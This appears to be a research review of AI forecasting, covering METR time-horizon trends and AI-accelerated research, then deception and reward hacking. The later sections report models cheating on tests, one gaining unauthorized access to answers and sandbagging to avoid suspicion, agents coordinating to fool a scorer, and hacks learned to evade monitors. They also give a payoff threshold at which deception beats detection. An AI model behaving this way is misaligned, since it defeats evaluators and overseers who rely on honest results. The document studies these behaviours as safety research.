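Cotra had raised this kind of estimate to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth continued. The table projects task length from the same starting point using three of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | February 2026 | November 2026 | End of 2026 |
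|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 hours | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 118 days | 7.8 hours | 43 hours | 51 hours |
| 3.5 months | 8.2 hours | 54 hours | 66 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | about a work week | not yet known |

The February estimate was for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first put it at 14.5 hours, then corrected a modeling error. The estimate's 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts for that month, so the measurement alone could not rule out any of the three trends. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded task set was nearly saturated, and it now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

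Cotra relied more on the individual results. The set had 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In six attempts at each, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them every time. These results are decent evidence that the model is strong, but people had been timed on only five of the 19 tasks.

By November, the reported time horizon was about 40 hours, or one work week. This was close to what the 118-day doubling time that METR published in March 2025 implied. Cotra concluded in a footnote that extrapolating from the previous year would have been better than extrapolating from the previous seven. Cotra's revised guess in March was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, which may have been an overcorrection, judging by the November figure. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again in between.

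Using only recent data is also risky, because estimates from a single year rest on a few models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for that year so far. Nobody could know in early 2025 whether the faster growth would last.

### How other forecasters did

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

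| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard problems with known answers | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

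Todd had been more optimistic about the two benchmarks than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress well. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right.

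Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small gain, although on a log scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. OpenAI had plotted its programming scores on a log scale for the same reason.

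One forecaster chose these questions, and the misses are not independent. Someone who underestimated the overall pace of AI progress would get the mathematics, programming and revenue questions wrong together.

### Mathematics before the autumn of 2026

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Those are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

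Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Few people predicted the advance. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Benchmark scores gave some warning, since scores on FrontierMath had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. But FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd expected a larger gap between solving those and finding something new. No one had measured how the score related to success on open problems, so even a perfect forecast of it would not have shown when the first famous proof would come.

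### A wrong rate and a jump

Cotra's forecast of time horizons and the 3-hour forecast that most of the LEAP panel made for the 80 percent horizon both seem to have missed because they assumed the wrong growth rate. Horizons kept growing exponentially, and a forecaster who used a doubling time of about four months instead of seven would have come close. The record on open problems seems different, because the number of solved problems of that rank stayed at zero until the first was solved, so forecasters had no growth rate to correct.

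The sudden run of proofs may reflect a smooth rise in the underlying ability. If a model's chance of solving a given open problem rose steadily from one in a million to one in a hundred, repeated attempts on many problems would start to produce proofs in quick succession. Hu and colleagues used their PassUntil method to find hidden progress of this kind on programming problems. Nobody measured it on open mathematics problems early enough to forecast the proofs.

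Over a short period, it is hard to tell whether a forecast assumed the wrong growth rate or missed a single jump. If time horizons double every four months and a forecaster assumes seven, the true horizon is 1.6 times the forecast after six months, 2.4 times after a year and 5.9 times after two years. A single jump that doubles the horizon leaves the forecast too low by a factor of two from then on. The two errors are the same size at about ten months, and METR's confidence intervals are often too wide to show whether the error is growing or constant.

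Reasoning about causes can also predict a jump that doesn't happen. Greenblatt had thought it fairly plausible that much more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, would raise the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes. Developers had scaled up this training as expected, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

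### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple mechanism for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. It succeeds only if it gets through every minute, so its chance of success on a task of length t is

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/T}$$

where T is the 50 percent horizon. This is the exact-match formula p^L with minutes in place of tokens. Success reaches 80 percent when 2^(−t/T) = 0.8, or t = 0.32T, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent one.

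The measured ratios are lower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's results, in which GPT-5's horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Those of OpenAI's earlier model o3 were 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The next table compares Ord's formula for GPT-5 with the type of curve METR uses, drawn through both measured horizons.

| Length of task | Constant risk | S-shaped curve |
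|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

The mismatch may come partly from METR's choice of curve, which tends to fit too shallow a slope. The largest correction that METR considered reasonable for recent models was a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. For GPT-5, that would give a ratio of 0.36, in line with Ord's formula. Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are instead too high by an order of magnitude, because hard tasks of a given length lower success more than easy ones raise it.

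GPT-5's results on individual tasks rule out the simplest version of Ord's model. If GPT-5 had the same 50% chance of passing every task near its horizon, it would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64, but it did so on about one in three. Tasks of equal length must therefore differ greatly in how likely GPT-5 is to fail them.

The risk of failure could still be constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a 50 percent horizon of 30 minutes and the other half have a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours. The average success rate then falls to 80 percent at about 20 minutes and to 50 percent at about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, which is close to the measured values. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the average success curve even though each task follows Ord's formula exactly.

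Ord's formula converts between horizons at different levels of reliability. By this formula, the 99 percent horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50 percent horizon, so it would take about six doublings to reach the current 50 percent horizon, or two years if horizons double every four months. The wait would be longer if the flatter S-shaped curve is right. METR has not measured 99 percent horizons because that would take many more very short tasks. The formula doesn't predict how T grows, so a forecaster still needs the trend for that.

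Cotra gave a causal reason why that growth might speed up. A one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces. Once agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some of them could manage others and make progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, but wrote in March 2026 that if a colleague's version of the argument was right, horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially "about now". The reported doubling time in November was 3.6 months, almost the same as in 2025, so that acceleration had not appeared. However, METR chooses tasks that are hard to split, which would make such an acceleration difficult to see.

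### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project adds a different mechanism, assuming in its models that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. This produces better systems sooner, and those systems then do even more of the research. The project's scenario AI 2027, published in 2025, described how this might lead to superhuman AI within three years.

Early critics questioned the project's use of a superexponential, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, to extend METR's data. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The first five take 16.4 months, compared with 20 on an ordinary exponential, and at 16.4 months the two curves still differ by less than a factor of two. METR's measurements are often uncertain by that much, so data from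 the first year and a half can't show which curve is right, even though the curves diverge sharply later. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes this objection and estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential.

In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's superexponential line reached an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The line was too early, since the best model did not reach even 3 hours until April 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to 75 percent in July. They also expected that, before counting any help from AI, progress would slow because training compute and research staff would grow more slowly.

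Then the project's forecasts moved sharply in the other direction. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

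Less than three months earlier, a multiplier of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of their own model. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had put a 50 percent chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After the update, all the authors thought the milestone was likely to come in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

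They reached that view by several routes:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 multiplier | February 2027 |

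Only the last row includes AI's effect on further research, and its date is the least secure. The team kept the model's existing assumptions and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. If fewer than 4 percent of the simulations matched, the new date comes from the model's fastest few runs, which may be right or may match for the wrong reasons. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a multiplier of 1.2 in May, because that multiplier implied slower growth than most of the remaining runs had. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

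So the project had predicted that growth would speed up, because AI 2027 centers on AI accelerating AI research, but it had not predicted by how much or when. The scenario's progress was faster than actual progress on most measures, but slower on task length. The November forecasts were fitted to the faster growth after METR reported it, and most of them extrapolate the trend, which doesn't require a model of the feedback from AI to research.

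They also depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the published capability scores and found that they are also consistent with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone but not against this combination. If part of the gain was a jump, extending the recent average rate into 2027 would overestimate later progress.

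### Evidence for slower progress on real work

METR's trend covers tasks that a program can check, and AI is weaker at tasks where success takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on test design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few judgment-based tasks to fit a trend to them.

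In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasters should use data from inside AI companies instead. By Naam's estimates, the 80 percent horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. The figures in AI 2027 were more than 100 times as long.

Progress could still be fast despite a gap of that size. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about 20 months. Naam also makes the stronger claim that real-world horizons are growing more slowly, based on OpenAI's, which rose much less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period for measuring growth, and Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a capability index instead of taking them from METR's tests. Some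 of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But if the slower growth continues, the delay will lengthen each year, and a date for automated research predicted from METR's trend will be too early.

Politics could delay it as well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, December 2026) noted that extending straight lines on log plots had worked well for capabilities and badly for politics. For example, AI 2027 predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the leading ones still compete. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that no government or company deliberately slows development, and neither their model of research nor METR's trend can estimate how likely such a slowdown is.

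## Deception and reward hacking predicted from training incentives

METR's trend measures what agents can do, not whether they cheat or deceive. In 2023 there were few measurements of cheating or deception to extrapolate from. That year Steinhardt, who had already argued that forecasters can't rely on extrapolation alone, tried to predict both behaviors from the incentives that training creates.

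The forecast was about reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a famous early case, a program playing a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points.

### Two principles

Steinhardt's first principle is that a capability is likely to emerge if it would lower training loss, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex heuristics tend to replace simpler ones as models grow and train on more and better data.

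The first principle fits several known cases. Arithmetic helps a model predict text that contains sums, and working out what task is under way helps it predict what comes next. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, fits less well, because it made small models worse on several tasks and helped only very large ones. Steinhardt used the second principle to explain this, arguing that small models get lost in a long chain of steps and so do better answering directly. People switched models from direct answers to chain-of-thought by changing their prompts, but a network can also switch strategies internally, as when the circle algorithm replaced memorized answers in Nanda and colleagues' grokking runs.

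Steinhardt knew these outcomes when he chose the principles, so the fit is only weak evidence that they can predict anything. Later work gives the second principle some independent support. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. It first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for that corner, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each switch made its strategy more complex and brought it closer to the best possible reward.

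### The 91 percent threshold

Steinhardt defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor, instead of doing the task, because doing so earns an equal or better reward. The definition does not require intent, and it covers mild cases that already existed, such as chatbots that denied having political opinions and then expressed some. He expected more deception as developers collected more human ratings, as conversations got longer, and as models became able to act outside the chat window.

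Blatant deception, such as fabricating evidence, is risky because a rater who notices it will mark it down heavily. Suppose that a good answer earns 6 points out of 7, an undetected deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. If p is the chance of going undetected, deception pays when

$$6.5p + 1(1-p) > 6$$

which means p > 10/11, or about 91 percent. A model that maximizes reward would never deceive at 90 percent and always deceive at 92, so deception could appear suddenly in a model that was already good at it.

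Steinhardt added that the real change would be smoother, because some inputs are easier to deceive on than others. The table illustrates this with an invented spread, in which the log-odds of success are normally distributed across inputs with a standard deviation of 1.

| Typical chance of going undetected | Share of deceptive answers, all inputs alike | Share of deceptive answers, inputs vary |
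|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 75% | 0% | 11% |
| 90% | 0% | 46% |
| 95% | 100% | 74% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% |

The rise is still steep, but it gives some warning.

The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs. If the task is so hard that an honest attempt earns only 3 points, deception has the higher expected score once its chance of success exceeds 36 percent. If getting caught scores no worse than failing honestly, any chance of success favors deception. We should therefore expect models to cheat first on tasks they can't do. A chess test by Palisade Research, described in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), fits this prediction. The researchers told models to win against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of its runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88 percent and never won a normal game.

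A more serious problem with the sudden jump is that, below the threshold, training penalizes each attempt at deception, so attempts become rarer. A model that has stopped attempting deception cannot learn by trial and error that it would now succeed. For it to start deceiving suddenly, the model would have to work out in advance that deception would be rewarded.

Steinhardt made a similar argument about optimization, by which he meant choosing among many possible actions based on their long-term consequences. Training a model to predict text by or about people who make plans rewards some ability to plan, and a better planner can find more ways to exploit a flawed reward. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that emergent deception and emergent optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

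Researchers had some evidence about reward hacking to extrapolate from. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking could emerge abruptly as agents became more capable. The same year, Gao and colleagues found smooth scaling laws for a related problem, overoptimization. In overoptimization, a model exploits errors in a second network that developers have trained to imitate human ratings. The problem grew worse as the model trained more against that network or had more candidate answers to choose from.

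### Hacking and seeking reward in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is now common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with other tracker figures that Faisal (2026) reported in December in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
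| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

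Most of this cheating exploits automated checks, whereas Steinhardt's argument was about deceiving people. Some cases are closer to what he described. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A low cheating rate also does not show why a model behaves well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. The spinning boat hacked its reward but had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a test but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. A sudden onset of cheating requires a model like this, which could start to cheat as soon as it judged that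 it would get away with it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) finetuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

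They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points.

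In 14 other coding evaluations, the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The models' tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that this run made the model more sensitive specifically to its grader, as one would predict from the training incentives. The evidence does not cover the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

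The result may not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, so the reason for the different results is unclear. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behavior across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. The outcome therefore depends on what developers reward, which a forecaster who reasons from incentives must also predict.

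Reasoning from incentives also failed to predict some of the behavior that came with reward hacking. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Hubinger (2025), gave a model information about ways to hack rewards, then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to hack, which did not surprise them, but they had not expected it to also cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, which it was not trained to do.

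### Whether the onset was sudden

The behavior has appeared, but nobody has shown that it emerged the way the threshold argument describes. Showing this would require a series of comparable models in which deception stays near zero, then jumps once the models become good enough to escape detection. Højmark and colleagues' style tests come closest to such a series, and they show an upward trend with no clear jump. The promise test compares only two checkpoints, and the chess test only two generations of models, so neither can show whether the behavior increased gradually or suddenly.

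Cheating rates have also fallen. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in one standard setup, yet GPT-6.2 Sol has one of the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests differ, but these figures are not evidence that cheating simply rises with capability. Developers presumably trained against cheating, which may have reduced it but may also have made some of it harder to detect. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

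Some apparent jumps come from the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When agents had no record of their teammates' work, 33 percent cheated in the first round. The models' training was unchanged, but 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated.

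The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thorough the audit is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models and found that 37.1 percent of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. An earlier audit of successful attempts had found 3.4 percent. Part of this tenfold difference could come from closer inspection or different conditions, so plotting the two figures over time could overstate the rise in cheating. Stern warnings cut the share of attempts with cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent, although they made four of the models cheat more.

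### What would have counted as a miss

Almost any ability would lower the loss on some text, so the first principle identifies a huge number of candidates but does not rank them or predict when they will emerge. Steinhardt also noted that a useful capability might never emerge, because the loss could stop falling first or other abilities could reduce it instead. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection that no data could refute such a claim therefore applies here too. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues is easier to refute, because it at least predicts that networks will first learn the skills that are useful most often.

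The forecast about reward hacking was more specific, since it named a behavior and gave a probability. But it had no deadline, and neither outcome would have been strong evidence against a probability just above 50 percent. A simple baseline forecast would also have been right, because programs had been exploiting flawed rewards in games for years and one could expect language models trained by reinforcement to do the same. Steinhardt's argument added reasons to expect the problem to grow as models became more capable and better at planning, and that part has held up reasonably well. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

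### Calculating how a trait spreads

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. This formal framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that had mostly been qualitative. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning setups.

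*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, and training that multiplies the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the equation becomes

$$\Delta q = \frac{q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)}{\bar r}$$

Here q is the share of attempts with the trait, r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it, and r̄ is the overall average. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.5 on average, cheating attempts earn 0.75, and 0.1 percent of attempts cheat at the start. The share that cheat rises to 5 percent after ten rounds of training, 30 percent after 15 and 77 percent after 20. The advantage of cheating is the same throughout, even though the onset looks sudden. If cheating starts a hundred times rarer, the same rise comes about 11 rounds later.

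Estimates of the starting share and the advantage would therefore add a date to the prediction from Steinhardt's principle, which lacks one. Repeated sampling, as in the PassUntil method, could measure a very small starting share. The advantage is harder to estimate because it changes as developers fix flawed graders and add monitors during training.

The equation also shows two ways that reasoning from incentives can fail. If no attempt has the trait, q is zero and stays there, however large the reward would be. A trait can also spread without earning reward itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common because it tended to accompany actions that did.

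Reward seeking may have an advantage over narrower tricks because reasoning about the grader can be reinforced in every training environment, while a trick that works in one of 100 environments is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* builds this into a toy model, in which more varied training can compensate for reward seeking being rarer at the start. The boundary between runs where reward seeking wins and runs where it loses is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Researchers could look for such a boundary in small language models by varying the number of environments. One commenter pointed out that the result depends on reward seeking transferring between environments more easily than the model learns each local skill.

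Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are common early get reinforced more often and crowd out the rest. Two models trained on identical rewards could therefore end up with different strategies if they start with different tendencies, so a forecaster would have to examine the model before reinforcement learning as well as the rewards.
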